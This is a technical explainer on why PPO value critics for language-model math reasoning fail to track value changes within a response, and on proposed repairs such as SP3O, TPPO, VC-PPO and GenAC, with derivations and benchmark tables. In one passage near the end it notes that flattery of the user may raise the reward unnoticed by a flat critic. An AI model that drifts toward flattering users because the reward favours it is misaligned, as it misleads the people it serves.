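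A critic's predictions can be right on average and still fail to move when the policy makes a mistake. For credit assignment the movement matters, even at $\lambda = 1$, where a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before it. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, point out, the reward cancels when one compares neighboring tokens in the same response:

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

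If the critic predicts the same value throughout the response, every token gets the same credit, much as in GRPO, and the critic provides only a baseline for the prompt.

### A tuned critic on competition math

In the best-known test of this kind, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, after fine-tuning it on worked solutions. They left the penalty for drifting from the reference model out of the reward, so the critic's target was the probability of success. They then split solutions into steps, each roughly a clause or a line of algebra, and sampled 256 continuations at every step to get a reference value.

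A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the reference. The share of the critic's predictions that were correct started low and gradually rose to 65 percent. The critic often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to prefixes from which the policy nearly always succeeded.

VinePPO replaces the critic with a small number of fresh continuations per step, nine by default, and scored 70 to 90 percent on the same measure. When the true value lies between 0.2 and 0.8, an average of nine outcomes lands within 0.05 of it less than a third of the time. VinePPO could therefore score 70 percent or more only if most prefixes had true values outside that range, where the outcome is nearly settled. This means the critic's 65 percent also came from a test in which most of the true values were close to 0 or 1.

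Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from a shared prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The critic's accuracy stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly, while VinePPO's sampled averages identified the best step far more often.

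The critic's error also grew as the response went on. The error of the sampled averages shrank toward the end, as one might expect, since a nearly finished solution leaves less to predict. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorized early prefixes, which resemble its training data, and could not generalize to the more varied later ones.

Yet the critic had passed a standard check. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in value that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks. They interpreted this in the usual way, as a sign that the critic was well trained.

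### Whether the prediction moves when the value does

The solutions in that study were at most 1,024 tokens long, which is short for a reasoning model. In October 2026 Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO on about 30,000 math problems and examined the critic at five checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they sampled eight responses to each of the same 64 training prompts. They then estimated the value at nine points in each response, spaced from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, by sampling 128 continuations from each point.

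One test compared only the direction in which the critic's prediction and the sampled value changed between neighboring anchors. The directions matched 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last, so the critic was no better than chance at the start and somewhat worse after more training.

One of their examples shows how large a critic's error can be. A response moves from the correct statement that $\sin^2 x = 0$ when $a = 0$ to the false claim that the only solution is $x = 0$. The sampled value falls by 0.992, from near-certain success to near-certain failure, but the critic's prediction rises by 0.036.

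The critic could score below 50 percent without having learned values backward. The test compares only the signs of changes, so a tiny downward drift in the predictions along every response would produce such a score if sampled values rise more often than they fall. The test also excludes pairs of anchors with identical sampled values, which made up about a third of all pairs at the first checkpoint and half at the last. Two averages of 128 outcomes rarely match unless nearly all the outcomes are the same, so in most of these stretches the policy was already almost sure to succeed or almost sure to fail.

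Li, Yan and colleagues had described this problem a month earlier in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026). They named it value flattening, meaning that the critic's predictions stay nearly constant within a response while the true value changes sharply. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, and compared the critic's predictions with reference values at 20 points in each of 64 responses. The last point was the end of the response, where the outcome is known. At each of the other 19, they estimated the value by sampling between 128 and 256 continuations, stopping early once the estimate was precise enough. Between neighboring points, the change in sampled value ranged from zero to nearly the full range, but the change in the critic's prediction stayed close to zero regardless of how much the sampled value changed.

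They also found that, over training, the critic's average prediction for a response became better at separating correct responses from wrong ones. Meanwhile, its predictions became flatter within each response, as the share of all variation in its predictions that occurred within responses fell.

Li and colleagues studied the effect without language by training a critic on FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. They compared the critic's prediction for each square with the true chance of reaching the goal. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate.

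An earlier, more informal observation supports this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to use a PPO critic to measure confidence in each step. The critic's prediction did not fall at errors, and it rose when the response verified a conclusion but not at the earlier steps that led to it. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which concerns the final answer rather than the current step. That can't be the whole explanation, because an accurate forecast of final success would also fall at an error from which the policy seldom recovers and rise at the step that made the conclusion reachable.

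### How explained variance can be high when ranking is at chance

Kazemnejad and colleagues computed explained variance as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_g (v_g - \hat v_g)^2}{\sum_g (v_g - \bar v)^2},$$

where $v_g$ is the sampled value of prefix $g$, $\hat v_g$ is the critic's prediction and $\bar v$ is the average value over all prefixes. A perfect critic scores 1. A critic that always predicts the overall average scores 0. The sums run over prefixes from many prompts, and prompts differ enormously in difficulty, which is enough to explain the puzzle.

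In a hypothetical training set, the policy solves half the prompts 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. A crude critic that uses only the prompt predicts 0.95 throughout every response to an easy prompt and 0.05 throughout every response to a hard one. Half of all responses succeed, so the variance of the rewards is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The variance remaining around the critic's predictions is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. The critic therefore explains $1 - 0.0475/0.25$, or 81 percent, of the variance in rewards, even though it captures none of the changes in value within a response.

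To compare it with a perfect critic, suppose also that every response has one decisive step, exactly halfway through. The true value equals the prompt's success rate before that step and is 1 or 0 afterward, because the outcome is then certain.

| | Critic that uses only the prompt | Perfect critic |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, against final rewards | 0.81 | 0.905 |
| Explained variance, against true values | 0.895 | 1 |
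| Picks the one good step out of five | 20% (guessing) | 100% |

Even a perfect critic scores below 1 against final rewards, because nobody can predict the outcome exactly before the decisive step. It scores less than ten points higher than a critic that ignores the response entirely. The critic that ignores the response would also do well on the other measure that Kazemnejad and colleagues used, because it is within 0.05 of the true value at 97.5 percent of prefixes. Its large errors, of 0.95, all fall in the second half of the one response in twenty that goes against expectation, such as a failure on an easy prompt. Someone investigating a model would most want to understand those responses, but they hardly affect the average.

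The figure of 81 percent depends more on the mix of prompts than on the critic. If the success rates were 80 and 20 percent, the same kind of critic would explain 36 percent of the variance in rewards, and if the policy solved every prompt half the time, it would explain none. Explained variance is therefore hard to compare across training sets or across stages of one run.

A critic that used only the prompt could reach an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. The critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested ranked next steps with near-chance accuracy, which suggests that it relied mostly on the prompt, though none of this proves that it used only the prompt.

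Li and colleagues give a way to separate the two abilities. Write $q_{i,t}$ for the true value and $v_{i,t}$ for the prediction at anchor $t$ of response $i$, with bars for the averages over that response. The mean squared error for the response then splits exactly in two:

$$\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_t (v_{i,t} - q_{i,t})^2 = (\bar v_i - \bar q_i)^2 + \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_t \big[(v_{i,t} - \bar v_i) - (q_{i,t} - \bar q_i)\big]^2,$$

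where $m_i$ is the number of anchors. The first part is the error in the response's overall level. The second is the error in its ups and downs, and a critic can have a small total error while getting the second part entirely wrong.

Explained variance has another weakness when the trainer computes it against the critic's own training targets, because those targets contain the critic's earlier predictions when $\lambda$ is below 1. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with such targets at $\lambda = 0.99$. Explained variance quickly approached 1 because the critic was mostly predicting its own slightly older outputs, but training remained unstable. When they replaced the targets with the observed final rewards, explained variance dropped to a plausible level and training became more stable.

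Explained variance can reveal a broken critic, but a high value doesn't show that the critic's predictions follow the reasoning. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents that work in a computer's command line, used explained variance to choose learning rates. On runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, it rose from −39 to +0.11 when the critic's learning rate was raised from 10 to 20 times the policy's. At −39, the critic's squared error is 40 times the variation it is supposed to explain, and always predicting the average would be far better. A method called EVPO uses explained variance to decide when to rely on a critic.

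### How far the evidence reaches

The main measurements come from critics with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fitted critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found about the same error at every size, with wide variation between random seeds. They made conditions favorable by freezing the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, so that its values stayed fixed during training, and by tuning the learning rate and the amount of data for each critic size. They repeated every run with ten seeds.

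The standard critic ranked steps somewhat better than chance. It picked the best of two candidates 60.4 percent of the time, the best of four 38.8 percent and the best of eight 20.4 percent, where guessing would give 50, 25 and 12.5 percent. A critic that wrote out its reasoning before giving a number reached 71.1, 49.2 and 33.2 percent, so higher scores were possible on this test. The result from VinePPO is therefore probably slightly too pessimistic about critics in general, but a critic that picks the better of two steps only about 60 percent of the time is still a poor guide to any single step.

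Noise in the reference estimates explains part of these low scores. The difference between two averages of 128 outcomes has a standard error of up to 0.06, so a true change of 0.05 can appear with the wrong sign about one time in five. Noise also makes rankings unreliable when several candidate steps are equally good. It pulls scores toward chance, but it would not hide a strong ability. If a critic and the reference were each right about the direction 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, they would agree 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

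In one check, Wang and colleagues kept only the changes larger than one standard error. In another, they froze the policy and trained a standard critic on it, to see whether the critic had merely lagged behind a changing policy. With both precautions, the critic was right 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 49.6 to 52.7).

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how often a reasoning step changes the likely answer. They sampled 50 continuations after every step of math solutions by small Qwen3 models, and called a step consequential if it clearly changed the chance of reaching the response's final answer by more than 0.1. Only about 2 percent of steps were consequential, and fewer when the model reasoned at length before answering. With extended reasoning on, the chance of a correct answer stayed above one half from the first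 step to the last in 61 percent of responses. A flat value prediction is right for most of such a response and wrong only in the few places where the value changes.

The steps that change a model's chance of success are hard to spot from the text. In one solution, the model wrote at two different steps, in nearly the same words, that it may have made a mistake. The first step did not change its chance of reaching the correct final answer, but the second, where it found a sign error in a coordinate, raised that chance from about 52 to 94 percent.

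Du and colleagues then trained critics with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on the sampled values and tested how well they identified the consequential steps. They estimated how well a perfect critic could score given the noise, by using half of the continuations to predict labels made from the other half. In wrong answers, 55 to 60 percent of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5 percent were consequential, close to the estimated ceiling of about 61 percent. In correct answers, 8 to 16 percent were consequential, against a ceiling of 72 percent.

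These critics learned from sampled values rather than alongside a policy, so they had better labels than a PPO critic gets, though from fewer than 200 problems. They may have succeeded on wrong answers partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final result, which is easy to spot. This evidence suggests that a critic is more likely to show where a solution failed than where a good one succeeded.

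Li and colleagues chose the responses in their main illustration because the sampled value changed sharply in them, so the illustration shows how the critic behaves at sharp changes but not how often they occur. Their comparison of neighboring anchors avoids this problem but uses only 64 responses. The two largest studies of how value changes within responses are not fully independent, because several people worked on both. Each paper also proposes a new kind of critic, which looks better if the standard critic does poorly.

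The most serious doubt is whether the standard critics were well tuned. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched over many settings on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, then used the best ones for the 7-billion-parameter model. The PPO policy behind the 45.91 percent figure averaged 37.5 percent on seven math benchmarks. Li and colleagues reached 48.5 percent with standard PPO on the same base model and much the same benchmarks. The two runs used different training problems, which may explain part of the gap, but a critic from the stronger run might have done better on the direction test.

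The best counterexample is a critic that Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, trained with particular care for a 35-billion-parameter model. They froze the policy and the critic and compared the critic's prediction for each prompt with the average result of separate rollouts. The predictions tracked the results across prompts. In one response they show, the prediction also rises at sensible points, first when the model finds the candidate values and again when it works out the requested term, 4/5.

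The evidence for this critic is still much stronger across prompts than within responses. In Shen and colleagues' setup, a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. On easy prompts, the average advantage in failed responses of more than 20,000 tokens stayed below −1 throughout. The critic's average predicted return was therefore above zero, meaning better-than-even odds of success, even late in responses that were about to fail. They present this as a strength, because a failure on an easy prompt should count for more than one on a hard prompt. A critic that mainly estimated how easy the prompt was would also produce this pattern. Sampling continuations from late in those responses would show whether the policy could still have recovered.

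Nearly all of these measurements come from math problems with automatically checked answers, so they don't show how accurate critics are in chat. There, a reward model scores tone and helpfulness, and quality may build up more evenly over a response, which could make value easier for a critic to estimate.

### Reading a critic's predictions

A critic's predictions are a more reliable guide to the model when comparing prompts than when comparing steps within a solution. If a critic predicts 0.9 for one math problem and 0.2 for another, the policy is probably less likely to solve the second. If the prediction rises from 0.62 to 0.66 partway through a solution, that is only weak evidence that the policy's chances improved there, and they may even have fallen.

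A flat stretch in the critic's predictions is equally weak evidence. If the prediction does not rise when a draft begins to flatter the user, flattery may still increase the reward, because this kind of critic can give the same prediction before and after a change that decides the outcome.

When the policy is still available, a suspicious jump in a critic's estimates is easy to check by sampling 256 continuations from each side of the jump. That is enough to show whether the value really changed by more than about 0.1. A useful measure of the critic as a whole is explained variance, computed after subtracting each response's own average from both the predictions and the sampled values. A critic that uses only the prompt scores exactly zero on this measure.

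## Why do these critics fail, and can they be repaired?

Researchers have traced the failures to the labels a critic learns from, the similarity of neighboring prefixes, the way PPO starts the critic and passes the reward back to it, and the limits of a single pass through the network. They have proposed a repair for each. The repairs have raised policies' scores, sometimes by a lot, but the critics' accuracy has improved much less where researchers have measured it directly.

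### One label for the whole response

With a single final reward $R$ and $\lambda = 1$, every token in a response has the same training target, $R$. Li and colleagues show what this does to the squared error. Write $v_t$ for the critic's prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ for its average over the $T$ tokens of the response. Then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

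This follows from writing $v_t - R$ as $(v_t - \bar v) + (\bar v - R)$, squaring it, and averaging over the response. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions within the response. Li and colleagues call the variance term an implicit variance penalty.

Suppose the true values at three points in a response are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the response turns out to be correct. A critic that predicts exactly these values has squared errors of 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.22. Of this, 0.16 is the squared error of the average prediction and 0.06 is the variance across the three predictions. A critic that predicts 0.6 at all three points has no variance, so its error is only 0.16. The flat critic scores better here even though it is wrong at two of the three points. If the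 response had failed, the flat critic would still have had the lower error, 0.36 against 0.42.

This does not mean that squared error favors flat predictions in general. Wang and colleagues include the standard proof that the ideal critic predicts the true value. If a prefix has true value $q$, the expected squared error of a prediction $v$ is

$$q(1-v)^2 + (1-q)v^2 = (v-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $v = q$. Averaged over everything the policy might write from each of the three prefixes, the true values have an error of 0.18 and the flat critic has 0.24. The ranking reverses because many responses that pass through the first prefix go wrong before they reach anything like the third. A critic that lowers its predictions for those responses gains more than it loses to the variance term.

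In practice, the training data rarely includes those other responses. Two answers to the same prompt usually diverge after a few words, so nearly every longer prefix occurs only once, with one outcome. To learn that such a prefix has a value of 0.9 rather than 1, the critic has to generalize from similar prefixes. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 512 responses. If those averaged 2,000 tokens, each batch had about a million targets but only 512 outcomes. The flattening therefore comes from limited data and the path of optimization, and a critic with unlimited data and capacity would not show it.

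### Neighboring prefixes teach the same lesson

A prefix and its successor differ by one token, and the critic's hidden states for the two are usually very similar. With a linear value head, the predicted change in value is

$$v_{t+1} - v_t = \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{h}_{t+1} - \mathbf{h}_t),$$

so if the hidden state barely moves, the prediction barely moves either. The updates are also alike. Each token changes the value head's weights in proportion to $(v_t - R)\,\mathbf{h}_t$, and neighboring tokens have the same $R$ and nearly the same $\mathbf{h}_t$. Li and colleagues compared gradients for the whole critic and found that they stayed closely aligned throughout training, with less alignment between tokens that were further apart. A long run of neighboring tokens therefore acts much like one large update that raises or lowers the whole stretch together.

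The proposed repair, SP3O, trains the critic only at the positions 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95 percent. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and PPO uses those predictions as before.

Li and colleagues compared both critics with sampled values on Qwen3-4B-Base, subtracting each response's average so that only variation within a response counted. SP3O's squared error was 36, 11 and 21 percent lower than the other critic's at 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through the response. SP3O trains at those same positions, so the figures don't show how much the predictions in between improved.

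Using more positions did not help. With three, four or eight, the policy earned more reward in training than with the standard critic, but with 16 or 64 it lost most of that advantage. Their placement mattered even more. With positions at 30, 60 and 90 percent, policies averaged 45.6 percent on math benchmarks, and with positions at 20, 50 and 80 percent they averaged 44.7. With three random positions they averaged 36.6, slightly below standard PPO's 37.6.

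Li and colleagues infer from the poor result for random placement that spacing matters. But random positions are usually well spaced too. In a response of 4,000 tokens, the closest two of three random positions are 500 tokens apart on average. Random placement also leaves only three predictions in the variance term, so neither of the proposed causes explains why it failed. A simpler explanation is that random positions cover the whole response over time, so they push the critic in about the same average direction as the standard loss, with more noise. The fixed schedules may work because they skip the opening of each response, where the outcome is hardest to predict. That would fit Li and colleagues' observation that schedules covering later positions tended to do better.

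### A bad start and a fading reward

PPO can also fail long before flattening becomes the main concern. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems like those in AIME, a difficult American high-school math contest. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The automatic check gave no extra reward for short answers, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

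One fault was starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Used as a critic, it predicts rising values as a response gets longer, whether or not the reasoning has improved. GAE counts each rise as a positive temporal-difference error, so early tokens get inflated advantages. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias toward early tokens shortened the responses.

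The other fault was the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, which came from games and robotics. In GAE, a reward that arrives $n$ tokens later has weight $\lambda^n$. The same $\lambda$ is normally used to compute the critic's training target, which is the estimated advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction.

| Tokens until the reward | Weight at $\lambda = 0.95$ | Weight at $\lambda = 0.99$ | Weight at $\lambda = 0.999$ |
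|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 8,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.0003 |

With λ set to 0.95, less than 1 percent of the reward signal reaches a token 100 places before the end. The rest of that token's training target comes from the critic's own predictions, so a critic that starts out wrong mostly learns to reproduce its own errors.

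The repair, VC-PPO, has two parts. Value pretraining freezes the policy and trains the critic on observed final rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Decoupled GAE then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6 percent on AIME, GRPO 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9. With twice that limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9, but their scores on science questions and competitive programming were within a point of each other.

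The amount of critic pretraining made a large difference. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the model scored 20.6 on AIME with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longer pretraining made the critic overfit.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1. The policy scored 41.3 at 0.95 and 41.9 at 0.99, but only 29.4 at 1. At 0.95, the final reward directly affects only about the last hundred tokens, and the training signal for earlier tokens comes from short-term changes in the critic's predictions. If those changes were pure noise, the policy should have done worse than at $\lambda = 1$, but it scored 12 points higher. This is indirect evidence that a pretrained critic's predictions can be useful within a response. However, there is only one reported score per setting,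 and they did not compare their critic with sampled values.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, adjust the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives $\lambda = 0.95$ for a response of 400 tokens and 0.9975 for one of 8,000. GAE's lookahead is roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, so the formula always sets it to 5 percent of the response. The final reward still has almost no direct weight at the first token, about two billionths in a response of 8,000 tokens. Credit for the opening of a long response therefore depends almost entirely on the critic.

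On AIME, VAPO scored 60. It scored 11 without value pretraining, 33 without decoupled GAE, and 45 with a fixed $\lambda$ for the policy. DAPO, the refinement of GRPO, had scored 50 on the same base model. VAPO also includes four changes that don't concern the critic, such as a wider clipping band and extra imitation of correct answers. Removing any one of these lowered the score by 5 to 14 points, so we can't credit the critic alone for VAPO's lead over DAPO.

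Later results suggest that these repairs mainly help when PPO is badly configured. Wang and colleagues compared VAPO with a version of PPO that already used $\lambda = 1$ throughout. On math benchmarks, the two scored about the same on Qwen3-8B-Base (37.6 and 37.5 percent), and VAPO scored lower on the 4-billion-parameter model (32.0 against 34.6). Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from warming up the critic in a small test on 1,460 problems that their model could already solve. Poor initialization and a decaying reward signal also can't explain the flat predictions that Li and colleagues measured, because they used $\lambda = 1$ and trained the critic alone for 20 batches before updating the policy.

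### Adding up the evidence token by token

TPPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, changes how the critic builds its predictions. With a right-or-wrong reward and a fixed policy, each new token is evidence about whether the response will succeed. Bayes' rule gives the updated value:

$$V(s_{t+1}) = V(s_t)\,\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The probability of failure, $1 - V$, follows the same rule with $R=0$ in place of $R=1$. Dividing one equation by the other removes the shared denominator, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

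$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)},$$

where $\text{logit}\,V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$ is the log-odds of success. Each token adds an amount that depends on how much likelier it is in responses that will succeed than in responses that will fail. In the jacket problem, the second line raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9. The odds went from 2 to 3 up to 9 to 1, a factor of 13.5. So, after the first line, the model is 13.5 times as likely to write that second line in a solution that ends correctly as in one that ends wrongly.

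TPPO's critic outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ per token, adds these up from the start of the response, and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, the inverse of the logit:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\right).$$

The trainer still compares every $\hat V(s_t)$ with the final outcome, but it uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, instead of squared error. A standard critic has to move every later prediction to the new level to represent a lasting change in value, whereas TPPO needs only one large output at the decisive token, because every later sum includes it. The training signal for that output is therefore the sum of the errors at its own position and all later ones.

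A critic built on Bayes' rule can still be inaccurate. Any series of values strictly between 0 and 1, even a flat one, can be written in this form, so the design only changes which patterns are easy to learn. Wang and colleagues also note that the learned outputs need not match the true likelihood ratios.

In their cleanest test, they trained three critics on the same frozen policy and repeated the comparison of directions. Guessing would be right half the time in this comparison.

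| Critic | All measured changes | Changes larger than one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The improvement is real, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 52.6 to 55.3 for the last figure, but the critic still gets the direction wrong almost half the time. Changing only the loss made no difference. At the last checkpoint of full training, TPPO led by more, almost 7 points, because the standard critic had fallen below 50 percent while TPPO's was still at about 53.

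Wang and colleagues also report the size of the critic's outputs, which suggests that its value estimates drift slowly rather than jump. The outputs after the first had a standard deviation of about 0.002. For the value to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the log-odds must fall by 4.4. Over a 20-token sentence, that is 0.22 per token, about a hundred times the standard deviation, so the critic can rarely make such a change.

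The first output averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If these figures are typical of the trained critic, it starts at a value of about 0.49 for nearly every prompt, hard or easy, and its values reflect difficulty only as the response unfolds. A standard critic is best at comparing prompts, but TPPO's critic would not provide that information until well into the response. A version with a separate output layer for the first token varied more across prompts, but its training was less stable.

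### Can one pass through a network compute a value?

Shan and colleagues argue that a standard critic may lack the computing power for its task. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, applies a fixed number of layers to each token, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another. The problems such a network can solve fall within a complexity class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The class P contains every problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, even if each step depends on the one before. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are outside TC⁰. Feng and Zhong (2024) constructed decision problems whose value function is as hard to compute as anything in P.

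Intuitively, predicting whether a half-finished calculation will come out right can require finishing it. Adding parameters without adding steps would not help, which fits the finding that a critic's error did not shrink with its size. A critic that writes out its reasoning before making its prediction can take more steps by writing more tokens.

But this is a worst-case argument. It shows that some value functions can't be computed exactly in a single pass, but it doesn't show that the value functions of math problems are among them, and PPO needs only useful approximations. Some of the mistakes that critics miss also look easy to catch. In the example with $\sin^2 x = 0$, the critic only had to detect one false claim, and nothing in the theory implies that this takes more than a single pass. Critics of every size also learned from the same noisy outcomes, which could be another explanation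 for the flat scaling result.

GenAC, the reasoning critic that Shan and colleagues found better at ranking next steps, is a better test because it learns from the same kind of outcomes. It is a language model that reads the problem and the partial solution, writes a short analysis, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the trainer divides by 10 to get a value $\hat v$. The prompt also gives the policy's size and recent average success rate. GenAC learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$, so its best answer is the true value, to the nearest tenth. It gives one estimate for each segment of about 120 tokens.

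On a frozen policy, GenAC's mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for the standard critic. Each reference value was an average over only 16 continuations, which adds at most 0.016 of noise to each error. The true relative improvement is therefore probably somewhat larger than the 20 percent these errors suggest. On AIME problems and science questions, which neither critic had trained on, GenAC's error was about half the standard critic's.

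Unlike the standard critic, GenAC started from reasoning examples written by GPT-5 and had the success rate in its prompt. Removing either one raised its error only to between 0.056 and 0.058, so neither alone accounts for most of the gain. GPT-5 itself, given the same prompt and no training, had an error of 0.129. A stronger model may be better at judging whether a step is correct, but value also depends on how often this policy recovers from a mistake.

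In one example, GenAC lowered its estimate from 0.6 to 0.1 when the solution dismissed a valid answer, and identified the mistake in its analysis. A written explanation is convenient for a human reader, although the training reward depends only on the number. Generating the extra text also means that each training step takes about 2.1 times the computation of PPO and 3.8 times that of GRPO.

### Smaller critics and different losses

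Other repairs aim to reduce computation or make training more stable. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses critics much smaller than the policy. A single critic with 0.6 billion parameters could guide a policy with 8 billion, though less well than a full-size critic could. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single critic of 1.7 billion failed, but one of 4 billion worked.

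Averaging two small critics did little at first, because both started from the same pretrained model, saw the same data and made nearly identical predictions. Liu and colleagues then gave each critic a different half of the responses to every prompt. Two critics of 1.7 billion parameters could then guide the 14-billion-parameter policy, with peak memory about 20 percent lower than with a full-size critic.

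They also used disagreement between the critics to adjust the policy update. In one experiment, leaving out the 20 percent of tokens on which the critics agreed most improved accuracy by about 6 points. The tokens on which the critics disagreed most were typically adverbs and interjections, so strong disagreement is not a good guide to the important decisions in a solution.

Liu and colleagues found that larger critics produced better policies, while Shan and colleagues found that larger critics were no more accurate. Both results can be true, because Liu and colleagues judged critics by the policy's test scores and did not compare the critics' predictions with sampled values.

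*Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the critic's single output with a probability for each of many ranges of value, then averages the values, weighted by these probabilities. In Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, this gave more accurate values on reasoning prefixes and better policies than standard PPO. *EasyPPO* (2026) adjusts the critic's regression for noise. It reports steadier training and higher explained variance on programming tasks, though the higher explained variance may reflect only better comparisons between prompts.

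### Better policies, slightly better critics

The gains look much larger in the policies' scores. The table gives average accuracy on six or seven math benchmarks. For GenAC, the PPO column shows PPO with a pretrained critic.

| Repair | Base model | PPO | GRPO | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| SP3O | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| TPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
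| TPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| GenAC | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.4 | 50.2 | 51.9 |

TPPO raised the larger model's score by 8.4 points, yet its critic, tested on a frozen policy, predicted the direction of change correctly only about 54 percent of the time, up from 51. With GenAC, the critic clearly improved, but the policy gained only 1.5 points. That gain is uncertain because Shan and colleagues report one run of GenAC, while three runs of PPO with a pretrained critic ranged from 50.4 to 51.2.

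A policy can improve a lot without an accurate critic because at $\lambda = 1$, the setting in all these comparisons, PPO uses the critic only as a baseline. The critic's errors add noise but do not change the average policy gradient, so a repair can help by making training steadier. Wang and colleagues report that with TPPO, policy gradients were smaller and the policy's choices lost variety more slowly. In SP3O, adding the fourth training position near the end of long responses reduced repetitive output from 18.3 to 1.1 percent and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Slightly better credit assignment can also add up over millions of tokens, and these experiments do not separate its effect from that of steadier training.

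The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. On Qwen3-8B-Base, TPPO scored lower than the standard PPO run of Li and colleagues, so part of TPPO's 8.4-point gain may come from comparison with a weak PPO run.

At the last four of five checkpoints, TPPO's critic reportedly gave the advantage the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the standard critic did. This seems to be a much bigger improvement, but with $\lambda = 1$ a critic needs no knowledge of the reasoning to get the sign right. The advantage is then the reward minus the predicted value, so it is positive after a success for any prediction below 1 and negative after a failure for any prediction above 0.

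The main exception is when all the sampled continuations have the same outcome as the original response. The reference advantage is then exactly zero, and any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 counts as an error. Such cases were probably more common under standard PPO, where the outcome was more often settled early. The sampled value changed between neighboring points 14 to 20 percentage points more often under TPPO, and at each of the four checkpoints this difference was within 2 points of the gain in sign accuracy. Sign accuracy probably reflects how often each policy still left the outcome open, and is weak evidence of which critic followed the reasoning better.

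## Who still trains a critic in 2026, and when does it pay?

Most open reasoning models still learn without a critic, but in 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai brought one back to train agents, which are language models that work on a task over many turns, calling tools such as a command line and reading their output. In the comparisons so far, a critic helps most when rollouts are long and each update uses few of them. With large batches, a group average often does as well with less computation.

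### Which models have one

Z.ai used GRPO for its earlier GLM models, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For GLM-5.2, a model with about 750 billion parameters, Z.ai switched to PPO with a critic.

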